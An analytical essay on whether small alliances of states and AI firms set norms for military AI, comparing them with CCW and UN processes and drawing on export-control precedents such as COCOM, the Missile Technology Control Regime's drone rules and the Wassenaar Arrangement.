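# Whether small alliances of states and firms set the norms for military AI

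## What counts as setting a norm, and why small groups might do it

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces. Some uses are routine, such as predicting when a truck will need repair, while others directly affect who is killed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, lists intelligence analysis, advice to commanders and drones among the uses. Much of the public argument concerns one part of the field, autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

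International humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, already covers military AI. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Governments disagree about how those duties apply when software does part of the work, and about whether they need new rules. They have taken up these issues in multilateral forums, which are open to all or most states, and in minilateral groups, where a small number of states choose one another as partners and agree among themselves. The question is whether the small groups set the rules that armed forces follow in practice, and whether they do so faster than the multilateral forums.

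The main multilateral forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, passes non-binding resolutions on the subject. The smaller groups include AUKUS, made up of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose Pillar II covers advanced technology other than nuclear-powered submarines. NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI in October 2021. The United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and the Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) the same year. Both started with a few sponsors and then invited others, so they fall somewhere between multilateral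 forums and small groups. The export-control regimes, informal clubs of supplier states that agree which goods to license or refuse, long predate these efforts. The firms involved are mainly American developers of AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and their customer is the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025).

### Norms, laws and standards

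Scholars of international relations now rarely define a norm, according to *What Isn't a Norm* (2019), a review of the concept. The review quotes Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, which defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". For states and armed forces, a norm is a shared expectation about how they should behave, whether or not it is law. A state commits a legal wrong if it breaks a treaty it has joined, but breaking a norm that is not law risks its reputation and perhaps its good relations with other states.

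In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) use Finnemore and Sikkink's "life cycle" to describe how norms develop. During emergence, a few advocates propose a norm and frame it their way. If enough important states accept it, a cascade begins, in which each acceptance makes the norm more attractive to other states. Internalisation comes last, when states follow the norm out of habit. States may write the norm into law along the way, or never do so. On this account, an alliance that publishes a list of principles is only at the emergence stage, and it has not set a norm unless a cascade follows.

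A technical standard, by contrast, specifies how to build, test or connect equipment. Electronic Design's *What’s The Difference Between De Jure And De Facto Standards?* (2012) separates standards that a formal body ratifies from those that arise through market and vendor forces. PDF began as the second kind. Adobe published the format in the 1990s and no law made anyone use it, yet people came to expect that any computer could open a PDF. Publication alone did not achieve that. The PDF Association, the format's trade body, argues in *Both symbol and substance of interoperability* that PDF works because one company's software can read what another's has written, and both companies have reasons to keep it that way. PDF later became a formal international standard too, as de facto standards often do. A de facto standard is a rule or specification that others follow in practice without being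 obliged to. If every drone maker ended up using a three-country alliance's test procedure, that alliance would have set a de facto standard without a treaty.

### Three things called an alliance

People use the phrase "minilateral industry alliance" for at least three arrangements, and evidence about one may be of little use in understanding the others.

A "small alliance of states and firms" sometimes means a group of states whose ministers and diplomats negotiate a political promise, such as NATO's principles, with companies offering advice at most. In other cases, such as AUKUS Pillar II, governments bring firms into joint trials and procurement. Governments stay in charge, but the companies supply the systems being tested, and the result may be a data format, a test method or a joint purchase. People also stretch the phrase to cover firms that act through their own contracts, without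 any alliance of states. An AI firm's usage policy, which sets the terms on which customers may use its models, can forbid a military customer from doing something that no treaty forbids.

In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) followed AI diplomacy up to the middle of 2025 and concluded that states still decide the agenda, the text and how to carry it out, even where companies take part. His evidence comes from diplomatic forums and their non-binding commitments, so it leaves open whether the state or the firm prevails in a dispute over a contract. There, the firm can decline to sell, and the government can buy from a competitor or try to compel the firm.

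### Four tests

According to Sweijs and Romansky, a norm spreads more easily when key states can accept it, others can verify it, and someone can enforce it. The tests below closely follow these conditions and add time, because part of the case for small groups is that they act faster.

| Test | Question | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | How long until there is an agreed text or practice? | The group agrees well before a multilateral forum produces something comparable | The forum is as quick, or the group is quick only because its text asks for less |
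| Precision | Could anyone check compliance? | The text names a duty, threshold or test that an auditor could verify | The text relies on words like "responsible" with no measure attached |
| Outside adoption | Do non-members follow? | Outsiders copy the wording, buy to the specification or change their practice because of it | Only members use it, or outsiders reach the same rule by another road |
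| Staying power | Do members keep to it when it costs them, or when governments change? | The practice survives a war, a lost contract or an election | Members reinterpret it, ignore it or drop it |

Speed is the easiest of these to misjudge. A fair comparison sets principles against principles and binding rules against binding rules, not an alliance's list of principles, finished in a year or two, against a UN treaty that does not exist after more than a decade of talks. The GGE produced its own list of eleven principles in 2019, two years after it began work and two years before NATO adopted its six.

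Precise rules are unusually hard to write for military AI. Sweijs and Romansky point out that a weapon with AI may look exactly like one without it, that some systems can switch between operating with and without AI, and that a software update can alter a system after it has been inspected. So a text may be vague because its drafters were evasive, or because they didn't know how to verify compliance with anything more precise.

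The main danger with the last two tests, outside adoption and staying power, is applying them too generously. Two armed forces may adopt the same rule because each derived it from international humanitarian law, not because one followed the other. States also endorse texts for reputation or access to the meetings and change nothing, which scholars call norm signalling. The two tests should still carry the most weight. If a group writes precise rules quickly but nobody else follows them, the rules may be useful to its members, but they are not norms for anyone else.

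### Why a small group might move faster

The political economist Miles Kahler used the word "minilateralism" in 1992, but the journalist Moisés Naím popularised the idea in 2009. Naím argued in *Minilateralism* that large negotiations on trade, climate and nuclear weapons had stopped producing results, so governments should invite "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". He called this the magic number and estimated it for each problem. For climate change it was about 20, because the 20 biggest polluters produced 75 per cent of emissions. For nuclear proliferation it was 21, enough to include the recognised nuclear powers, the unrecognised ones and several other powers with a stake.

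People often cite Naím in support of alliances that fail his test. He chose countries for how much they mattered to the problem, whether or not they were friendly, while AUKUS and NATO chose members they trusted. A "magic number" for military AI would presumably have to include China and Russia alongside the United States, and no existing alliance does. Pearson notes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the United States and China both refused to sign the declaration of even the broader REAIM process in February 2026. Naím's argument that small groups can *solve* a problem therefore doesn't transfer to alliances of friendly countries, though the argument that they can agree quickly might.

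Founders of small groups pick states that already share their aim, which lets them avoid the hardest bargaining. In *The New “New Multilateralism”* (2015), the political scientist Stewart Patrick gives the example of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched with a handful of like-minded countries in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Other states could join later if they endorsed what the founders had already settled. In such an arrangement, a state that arrives after the drafting must accept the text or stay out.

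Fewer members also means fewer differences to reconcile. Any two governments may want incompatible wording, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the membership. Three states form 3 pairs, 32 form 496 and 128 form 8,128, though governments don't negotiate pair by pair.

Small groups tend to prefer voluntary codes, which parliaments don't need to ratify. They can also address one manageable part of a problem, such as testing one type of system, and leave the rest for later. They can send engineers and procurement officials instead of diplomats, and bring companies along. Patrick counts access to private expertise among the advantages of these arrangements, along with speed, flexibility and room for experiment. In the military case, a joint trial may even come before any text, so that officials write down a practice that already works.

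Each of these shortcuts has a drawback, since the group has left out the objectors, the legal force or the difficult parts of the subject. Patrick found little concrete evidence that informal groups deliver better results than formal organisations. His main example is the Major Economies Forum, which gathered the 17 largest emitters of greenhouse gases and was supposed to break the deadlock in the UN climate talks. By 2015 it had produced mostly summaries by the chair. He doubts that a smaller group helps when states strongly disagree about what they want. His *Four Contending U.S. Approaches to Multilateralism* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023) lists rigidity, bloc politics and lowest-common-denominator results as the faults of large bodies, and higher transaction costs, forum-shopping and weak enforcement as those of ad hoc groups.

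### The arithmetic of consensus

A simple model shows why size ought to matter so much when every member has a veto. Suppose each state accepts a given text with probability *p*, and each decides independently of the rest. The probability that all *n* of them accept is then

P(all accept) = *p*ⁿ

If each state is 95 per cent likely to agree (*p* = 0.95), the chance of consensus among 3 states, the size of AUKUS, is about 0.86. With 32 states, the current size of NATO, it falls to about 0.19. With 128, the number of parties to the CCW, it is 0.0014, or roughly one in 700. For 128 states to have even a 50 per cent chance of consensus, each would have to be about 99.5 per cent likely to agree.

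The CCW does reach agreement, although this model implies that it almost never should. The chair of the GGE told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The model is therefore wrong somewhere, probably in its assumption of independence.

States act in blocs rather than deciding alone. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 CCW parties in favour of moving to negotiations. If all 128 parties acted as eight blocs, each accepting with probability 0.95, the chance of consensus would be 0.66. Pressure may also keep a government with mild doubts silent if it would otherwise be the only one to object, and consensus requires only that no state objects.

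A chair can also soften the text until the objections stop, which amounts to raising *p*, each state's probability of accepting it. If *p* rises from 0.95 to 0.995, the chance that 128 independent states all accept goes from 0.0014 to about 0.53, but the text becomes less precise. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, even before the September text became public, campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of having tried to weaken it. In November the CCW's review conference again reached consensus, this time on what the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), called a "softened" agreement to continue discussions for two more years. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations, but the conference did not agree to do so.

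However states coordinate, the chance that all of them accept a text still can't exceed the chance that the least willing state accepts it. If 127 parties are certain to agree and the last has a probability of 0.1, the chance that all 128 agree is 0.1. As long as the text stays the same, adding members can lower this limit but can't raise it. A small group avoids the problem mainly because it chooses its members, and less because it has few of them.

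A group of three that decides by consensus will stall as surely as a group of 128 if one member refuses to agree, perhaps after an election. A large body can move quickly if it votes. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one of those five could have blocked it.

### Why outsiders might follow, or refuse

For a small group of allies, agreeing on rules quickly is easier than turning them into norms, which requires states that did not help write the rules to adopt them.

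States and firms outside a small group might adopt its norms so that they can buy or sell equipment. A government that wants to buy an allied system may have to accept the conditions attached to it, and a manufacturer that wants to sell to the allies must build to their specification. States might also want interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to exchange data and work together. A state that expects to fight beside NATO has a practical reason to test and label its software as NATO does. Others might simply want a text, because a defence ministry with few lawyers who understand AI will find it easier to adapt someone else's principles than to write its own. Sweijs and Romansky add that powerful states get more opportunities to persuade others, and that some governments follow them after weighing the advantages and disadvantages, with little regard to what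 the rule contains.

The most encouraging precedent in Patrick's account is the Financial Action Task Force, created in 1989 to combat money laundering. It had 36 members by 2015, but its standards reached far beyond them because it publicly listed which jurisdictions cooperated and which did not. Being listed as uncooperative hurt a jurisdiction because banks and investors took notice. It isn't clear that an alliance on military AI has any similar way to put pressure on non-members, apart from the sale of the weapons themselves.

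A state may refuse an alliance's terms because it can buy comparable drones from an outside supplier and so loses little by ignoring them. A state that had no part in drafting the terms may also object to the procedure, even if it likes the contents. Naím predicted that excluded countries would call the method undemocratic. He wrote that small deals should stay open to anyone willing to play by the original group's rules, and could grow into more inclusive ones. Open membership answers the complaint about exclusion, but not the complaint that the original group wrote the rules alone.

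Distrust may be the hardest obstacle. Sweijs and Romansky argue that whether a state adopts a norm depends partly on who adopted it earlier, and on whether it sees them as partners or likely enemies. The same list of signatories can therefore reassure one government and put off another. In *Making Sense of Minilateralism*, a Council on Foreign Relations companion piece to the 2015 article, Patrick warned that small groups could hasten the world's division into rival coalitions. If that is right, norms should spread along existing alliances and supply lines but not beyond them.

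### Fragmentation, and the reply to it

Military AI has what political scientists call a regime complex, in which many partly overlapping bodies deal with one problem and none of them is in charge. Sweijs and Romansky compared 13 international initiatives on AI, seven of them specifically military, and judged that they were neither designed to fit together nor competing outright. Natorski sees a paradox in AI governance generally, in that frameworks are multiplying while only a few states participate continuously in the most important ones. The worry is that governments will choose whichever forum has the weakest requirements, and that the formal bodies will fall into disuse.

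This objection reached the UN in June 2025, when Secretary-General António Guterres published a summary of states' views, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025). One view he reported was that initiatives outside the UN, "while useful", could lead to fragmentation, and that their outcomes did not take account of all the states concerned. Guterres was relaying what governments had told him, though people sometimes quote this as his own warning, and he did not say how many governments held the view. In his own, milder conclusions, he observed that states had so far considered military AI largely outside the UN and recommended a dedicated and inclusive process to deal with it.

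According to a less noticed passage in the same summary, several states opposed the very concept of norms for "responsible" development and use, arguing that it lacked consensus. This is more awkward for the small groups, because NATO, the Political Declaration and REAIM all use the word "responsible" in their titles.

Defenders of small groups reply that these groups contribute to the wider talks. The Diplomat (2018) argued in general terms for a division of labour in which small groups turn broad dialogue into concrete results, while multilateral forums give weaker states a voice and lend decisions legitimacy. For military AI, Persi Paoli and colleagues call REAIM and the Political Declaration "incubators for policy action" and credit them with the momentum behind the General Assembly's resolution of December 2024, the first UN resolution on AI in the military domain. The Netherlands and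 South Korea help fund the UNIDIR programme that produced this assessment, which is a reason for some caution, but the resolutions' sponsorship record supports the assessment. Bruun and colleagues show that the same two governments started REAIM and then put forward the 2024 resolution and, a year later, its successor, which drew 66 co-sponsors.

A small group that gets its subject onto the UN's agenda has done something useful, but it has set a norm only if its rules also reach the UN and others accept them. In 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In 2025 it scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, although five states, including the United States, opposed this.

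## Export-control clubs as precedent, from 1949

Export-control regimes, or supplier clubs, go back to 1949. Their record is long enough to show whether outsiders follow rules they had no part in writing, and whether members follow those rules when doing so costs them sales.

### How a supplier club works

Members of a supplier club first agree on a list of goods that none of them should export freely. The list describes each item by measurable characteristics, such as the range of a missile or the number of axes on which a machine tool can cut. Each member then puts the list into its own law. A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence, and that government decides. There is usually no treaty, and the club has no inspectors or court. The *Guidelines for Transfer* of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), for example, leave each government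 to apply them "in accordance with national legislation".

Members also need to know which licences the others have refused. If France turns a customer away and Italy sells it the same rocket motor, French industry loses an order and nobody is safer. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, members of the missile club share their refusals so that none of them gains commercially from another's restraint. In 2002 the US Congress's auditors found that 65 per cent of the club's members were not reporting refusals on time. Late or missing reports remained a problem afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*.

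| Club | Years | Members | Goods | What one member can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM | 1949 to 1994 | 7 at the start, 15 by 1953 | Arms, nuclear items and industrial goods for communist countries | Changes to the list, and other members' sales of embargoed goods |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 | 7 at the start, now 35 | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Changes to the list |
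| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | 42 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) | Changes to the list |

### COCOM and the propeller machines

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) grew out of private talks between the United States, Britain and France about trade with the communist bloc. The founders settled its framework in November 1949, and it began work on 1 January 1950. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, describes the members' agreement as probably unwritten. The members also kept their meetings and their list of controlled goods secret. West German officials told the study's researchers that COCOM would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

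COCOM had separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, and members argued mostly about the industrial list. The industrial list had three categories of goods, which were those members would not sell, those they could sell in limited quantities, and those they could sell if they watched how the buyer used them. By one estimate, the number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 in July 1958, as tensions eased and European governments pushed for more trade, and was 149 in 1976.

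Every decision had to be unanimous. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for a one-off exception, and representatives of all the members met weekly in Paris to consider the requests. They approved nearly all of them, refusing 12 out of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 out of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, although American companies made the most requests because they led the world in computers. These figures probably understate how strict the system was. Companies had little reason to file requests they expected to lose, and governments sometimes settled the most awkward sales privately, as when Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

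In the early years, COCOM's members had a strong reason to comply. US economic aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion in 1949, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, the United States could cut off aid to any country that shipped restricted goods to the communist bloc, though it never did. By 1955 trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid. The members stayed anyway, and according to a US official they invoked their right to override a COCOM refusal only about 12 times in 30 years. COCOM's rules therefore lasted after the incentive weakened, at least for sales that governments brought to the committee.

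COCOM had some effect on outsiders too. Sweden and Switzerland never joined, since they wanted to remain neutral, and their industries could supply some of the goods on its lists. Both still cooperated informally, if unpredictably. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed their cooperation to a wish to avoid a serious confrontation with COCOM's members.

The best-known breach of COCOM's controls became public in 1987, several years after the sales. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reconstructs the deal. In April 1981 a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links arranged to buy four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, for $17.4 million. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes and could cut submarine propellers smoothly enough to make them quieter. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company,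 supplied the computers and software to control them. Toshiba Machine also sold four smaller machines in 1983.

COCOM's members had agreed not to sell the Soviet bloc machine tools that could cut on three or more independent axes. The large Toshiba machines had nine, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that they had two. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its equipment was for a less capable model. Both ministries granted licences based on these descriptions. The rule was clear enough that the companies had to lie to get around it, but COCOM had no way to check their claims.

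Accounts differ on how the deal came to light. In one, an employee of a Japanese trading company tried to blackmail the others involved, then reported the deal to COCOM. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the deal. Only the national governments could punish anyone. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million, and Norway shut down the Kongsberg trading company. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy vary too widely to be of much use, from $1 billion to $100 billion.

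The US Congress considered bills to punish both companies. In a statement of 18 September 1987, the US government said the real problem was weak national export controls and told allied governments to fix them (Reagan Library, 1987). By then Japan and Norway had already strengthened their laws, according to US talking points in CIA files (1987). Both countries had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the United States. COCOM closed in 1994, after the bloc it targeted had collapsed.

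### The missile club and the states that never joined

The United States and six other countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987. They wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and later extended the aim to chemical and biological weapons. Missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km fall into Category I. Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" requests for these, whatever the buyer says they are for, and approve them only on rare occasions. Members may not export factories for making them. Category II covers less sensitive items, including drones that reach 300 km with a smaller payload, which members have more freedom to export.

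The guidelines are public and each state applies them through its own law, so a government can follow them without joining. China agreed to do so in 1992 and has never become a member. How well it has kept that promise is disputed. In Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and two colleagues report China's claim that the drones it exports fall just below Category I. However, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) cites press and expert reports that China has exported Category I drones. If China's claim is true, a non-member has designed its products around a limit that seven Western-aligned states wrote without it, which would be a strong example of outside adoption. It would also show that buyers lose little when a seller stays just under the limit.

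Most assessments of the MTCR's effect on ballistic missiles are favourable. In *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, Karp recalled that more than two dozen countries were starting work on long-range rockets in the late 1970s, and called the MTCR a major force in nonproliferation. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, argued that the spread of missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction had been remarkably limited, despite North Korea and Iran. Knox (2017), in a student thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, compiled data on all the ballistic missiles that countries held in May 2017, traced how they had spread by region and over time, and concluded that the regime had slowed their spread.

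A comparison over time can't separate the effect of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) from that of other changes after 1987, including the end of the Cold War and direct US pressure on particular programmes. Long-range missiles were also hard to build, and few countries could sell the parts. Drones are a more demanding test of the regime because new suppliers appeared.

### A drone above the threshold

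The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, can carry about 1,700 kg and fly about 1,850 km, which puts it well inside Category I even though it behaves more like an aircraft than a missile. EUNPDC's *Uncrewed military systems*, part of a European course on disarmament, explains that the drafters included drones in 1987 because they expected them to be another way of delivering weapons of mass destruction. Drones at that time were mostly used as practice targets or to carry cameras over short distances.

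For years the United States sold its large drones to very few countries. The Congressional Research Service lists France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom as the buyers of American Category I models. Others, including the United Arab Emirates, struggled to get them. Turkey also could not buy the American drones it wanted, and built its own drone industry.

China started selling armed drones in 2011. Only three countries had possessed them before then, and China went on to supply 11 customers, according to DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020), which summarises research by Horowitz and two colleagues. Their full analysis, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), examines which countries sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Up to 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference to either. From 2011, non-democracies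 were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them. The researchers attribute this to China's arrival as a seller, which helped non-democracies more than democracies.

The study covers the market as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the MTCR's effect. Its findings are consistent with the idea that a club of suppliers can restrain buyers as long as no outsider sells a good enough substitute. American restraint continued after 2011, but customers could now buy elsewhere. The findings also suggest that this restraint changed who bought armed drones and from whom, since most of China's customers were not democracies.

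Turkey then overtook China in sales of armed drones. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recorded 633 transfers of military drones between 1995 and September 2023. Since 2018, Turkey, China and the United States had made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent.

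Turkey has belonged to the MTCR since 1997 and did not need to break its rules to dominate this market. Its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kg, far below the threshold. The TB2 did well in wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and Turkey delivered it quickly. Members largely kept to the MTCR's precise rule, but it covered a kind of drone that most buyers turned out not to need.

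Horowitz (2017) had warned of this mismatch, arguing that modern drones resemble aircraft, which the regime was never meant to cover and which are too widespread for export controls to contain. The US government also wanted a change, partly because American manufacturers were losing sales. From 2017 it asked the other members to relax the rules for slower drones and revised the proposal several times to meet their objections. But changing the list requires consensus, and the others would not agree.

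On 24 July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would unilaterally treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they belonged to Category II. These included the Reaper, which cruises at about 370 km/h. Ford, the assistant secretary of state who had argued for the change, presented it in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) as a responsible way of applying the regime's presumption against such sales. Drone Wars, a campaign group, called it a breach of the agreement in its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022). The Biden administration kept the policy.

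The United States went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. Neither step changed the MTCR's text, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* notes that the State Department stressed its commitment to the regime.

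The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) therefore held up poorly in the case where following it was hardest on its founder, the United States. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could make it easier to justify loosening them for missiles. By contrast, *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for more radical reform so that the United States can supply partners with faster and more lethal drones and missiles.

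The MTCR sets a presumption against exporting drones above its threshold, but the United States was always free to approve an exception. CNAS found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones after the 2020 change, at least up to 2023. American export policies, the price of American drones and slow approvals may have limited sales as much as the MTCR's threshold did.

### The 2016 declaration on armed drones

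While the United States still favoured restraint, it also tried to write rules for drones outside the Missile Technology Control Regime. On 5 October 2016 the State Department published a joint declaration on armed drones. The declaration is the closest precedent for recent military AI texts, since it addressed how states should use a new weapon as well as who should get it. The Political Declaration of 2023 took the same short, non-binding form.

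The one-page 2016 declaration set out five principles. It recognised that international law applies to armed drones and asked states to export them responsibly, in line with existing control regimes. Exporters should consider whether a buyer had respected its international obligations, and should be open about their sales. Endorsing states would also keep discussing the subject as the technology developed. None of the principles included a test that an outsider could apply. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, said at the time that the declaration did not go far enough (Stimson Center, *Rachel Stohl quoted in Sputnik News on U.S. declaration on drone use*, 2016).

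JD Supra's *Armed Drone Export Control Update* lists 44 countries that joined the United States in the declaration at the start, including Germany, Japan, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. By September 2017, 53 states had endorsed it. The declaration was a success by number of signatures, but most of the countries that mattered to the drone trade stayed out. Jensen, in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*, noted the absence of two major suppliers, China and Israel, and two important buyers, France and the United Arab Emirates. Turkey, which would soon become the largest supplier, was not among the initial signatories either.

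The declaration was supposed to lead to specific standards, but they never followed. AIN's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016) reported a State Department spokesman's promise that the signatories and other interested countries would meet the following spring to work out the standards. In September 2017 non-governmental organisations were still advising on what the standards should contain. Their joint statement, on Amnesty International's website, asked for clear commitments in place of principles and for a process to review whether states had kept them.

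The change of government in Washington is probably the main reason. Donald Trump took office in January 2017, a few months before the talks were due to start. The United States had promised stricter standards, but that year it asked its MTCR partners for looser rules on drones, and in April 2018 it replaced the Obama administration's export policy with one meant to increase sales.

The absence of some suppliers made the task harder under any president. Standards that bound American manufacturers but not their Chinese, Israeli and Turkish competitors would have cost the United States sales and changed little for buyers. Soon after the launch, an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, predicted that the declaration would do little to slow the spread of armed drones and might damage US foreign policy by hindering American exports. The declaration also had no deadline and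 no secretariat to keep the work going once its sponsor lost interest.

### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

Unlike COCOM, its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, opened membership to any arms-producing state that met its criteria. The founding states announced the arrangement at The Hague in December 1995 and adopted its founding text, the Initial Elements, in July 1996. They brought in Russia, which COCOM had targeted. Today the 42 members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, but not China.

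Wassenaar has a munitions list and a list of dual-use goods. Some items on the dual-use list also appear on a "sensitive" list, and a few of those on a "very sensitive" one. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, members report licence refusals twice a year for basic items and within 30 to 60 days for sensitive ones, and should be extremely cautious about licensing anything on the very sensitive list.

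Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can't veto one another's sales, although COCOM members could. They can block revisions to the control lists, because the Arrangement states that it takes decisions by consensus, and Russia has done so. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* incorrectly says that members cannot veto these revisions.

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia vetoed additions to the control lists. The other members could not expel Russia without its own vote, and Russia valued its seat, partly because it could veto proposals that might harm its interests, according to an analysis summarised in WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls.

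The blockage was only partial. At their December 2025 meeting, members still updated entries on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and removed some temperature sensors from the list (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). The disputed items were mostly newer technologies, which a club has most reason to control early.

So the other members began to work around Russia. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden added some of the new technologies to their national lists, though these lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. In September 2024 the United States published controls on quantum computers, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and other advanced technologies. It had first reached broad technical agreement with partner countries,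 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024).

The European Commission could add goods to the common EU list only to reflect international commitments that member states had accepted, and Wassenaar had not formally adopted the controls. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted the additional commitments, including as members of Wassenaar. The Commission accepted this as sufficient. People call this approach "Wassenaar minus one", according to Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026). The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025 and published it on 14 November, after a period in which the European Parliament and national governments could object. The list also applies in Cyprus, the only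 EU country outside Wassenaar.

Like-minded states got around the blocked forum, but slowly. The American rule came about two and a half years after the invasion, and the EU list more than a year after that. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that these states adopted controls on items that members had already proposed and discussed inside Wassenaar. They could write precise rules partly because the larger body had done much of the technical work.

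### How far the analogy carries

The supplier clubs had most influence when their members controlled something scarce. Few companies, for example, could build a nine-axis milling machine the size of a house. Much military AI is software, which anyone who has a copy can easily duplicate, and it often runs on cameras, processors and small drones that ordinary customers can buy. Horowitz's argument about aircraft applies even more strongly here. By the time a club had added a target-recognition program to its control list, a competent engineer might have trained a replacement on public data.

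Even in the Toshiba case, part of the contraband was software, which would have been easy to smuggle. But the Soviet shipyard also needed the machines, and it signed a five-year service agreement for the computers. Software is easier to control when it depends on hardware or continuing support from the supplier.

Military AI is also harder to measure. An inspector can work out how far a missile flies or count the axes on a machine, but may be unable to tell from the outside whether a drone chooses its own targets. A club could still control physical parts or set limits on computing power. But manufacturers would have a reason to stay just below any such limit, and it might soon cover the wrong products, as the MTCR's did.

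Export rules also deal mainly with who receives a weapon, while the debate about military AI is largely about how armed forces use it. But the terms of a sale can restrict use too. Under the MTCR's guidelines, a government that exports a Category I drone must obtain a binding promise that the buyer will not pass it on without consent, and must take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses it only for the stated purpose. The United States inspects how some customers use the drones it sells them. A club that supplied military AI could similarly add a condition about human control. Licensing can also reward partners, as in the exemption that AUKUS members created for trade among themselves. These conditions and rewards work only on customers who can't get what they want elsewhere.

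Suppliers of AI arguably still have this kind of power. The most capable models require very large numbers of advanced chips. Making those chips requires lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Bora and Rueda (2025) describe how US action over ASML's exports led to calls for a common European policy. A few companies also train the leading AI models and can run them on their own servers, so customers never receive a copy and the company can withdraw access. This makes such a model easier to control than a missile, which the seller can't switch off after delivery.

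This power is greatest over the largest systems. An army may depend on a handful of suppliers for a general-purpose model to analyse intelligence, but it doesn't need a frontier model or a warehouse of advanced chips to make a small drone recognise a tank. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it can't recall the copies. Refusing to sell also gives the customer a reason to find another source or build its own, as Turkey did in developing a substantial drone industry.

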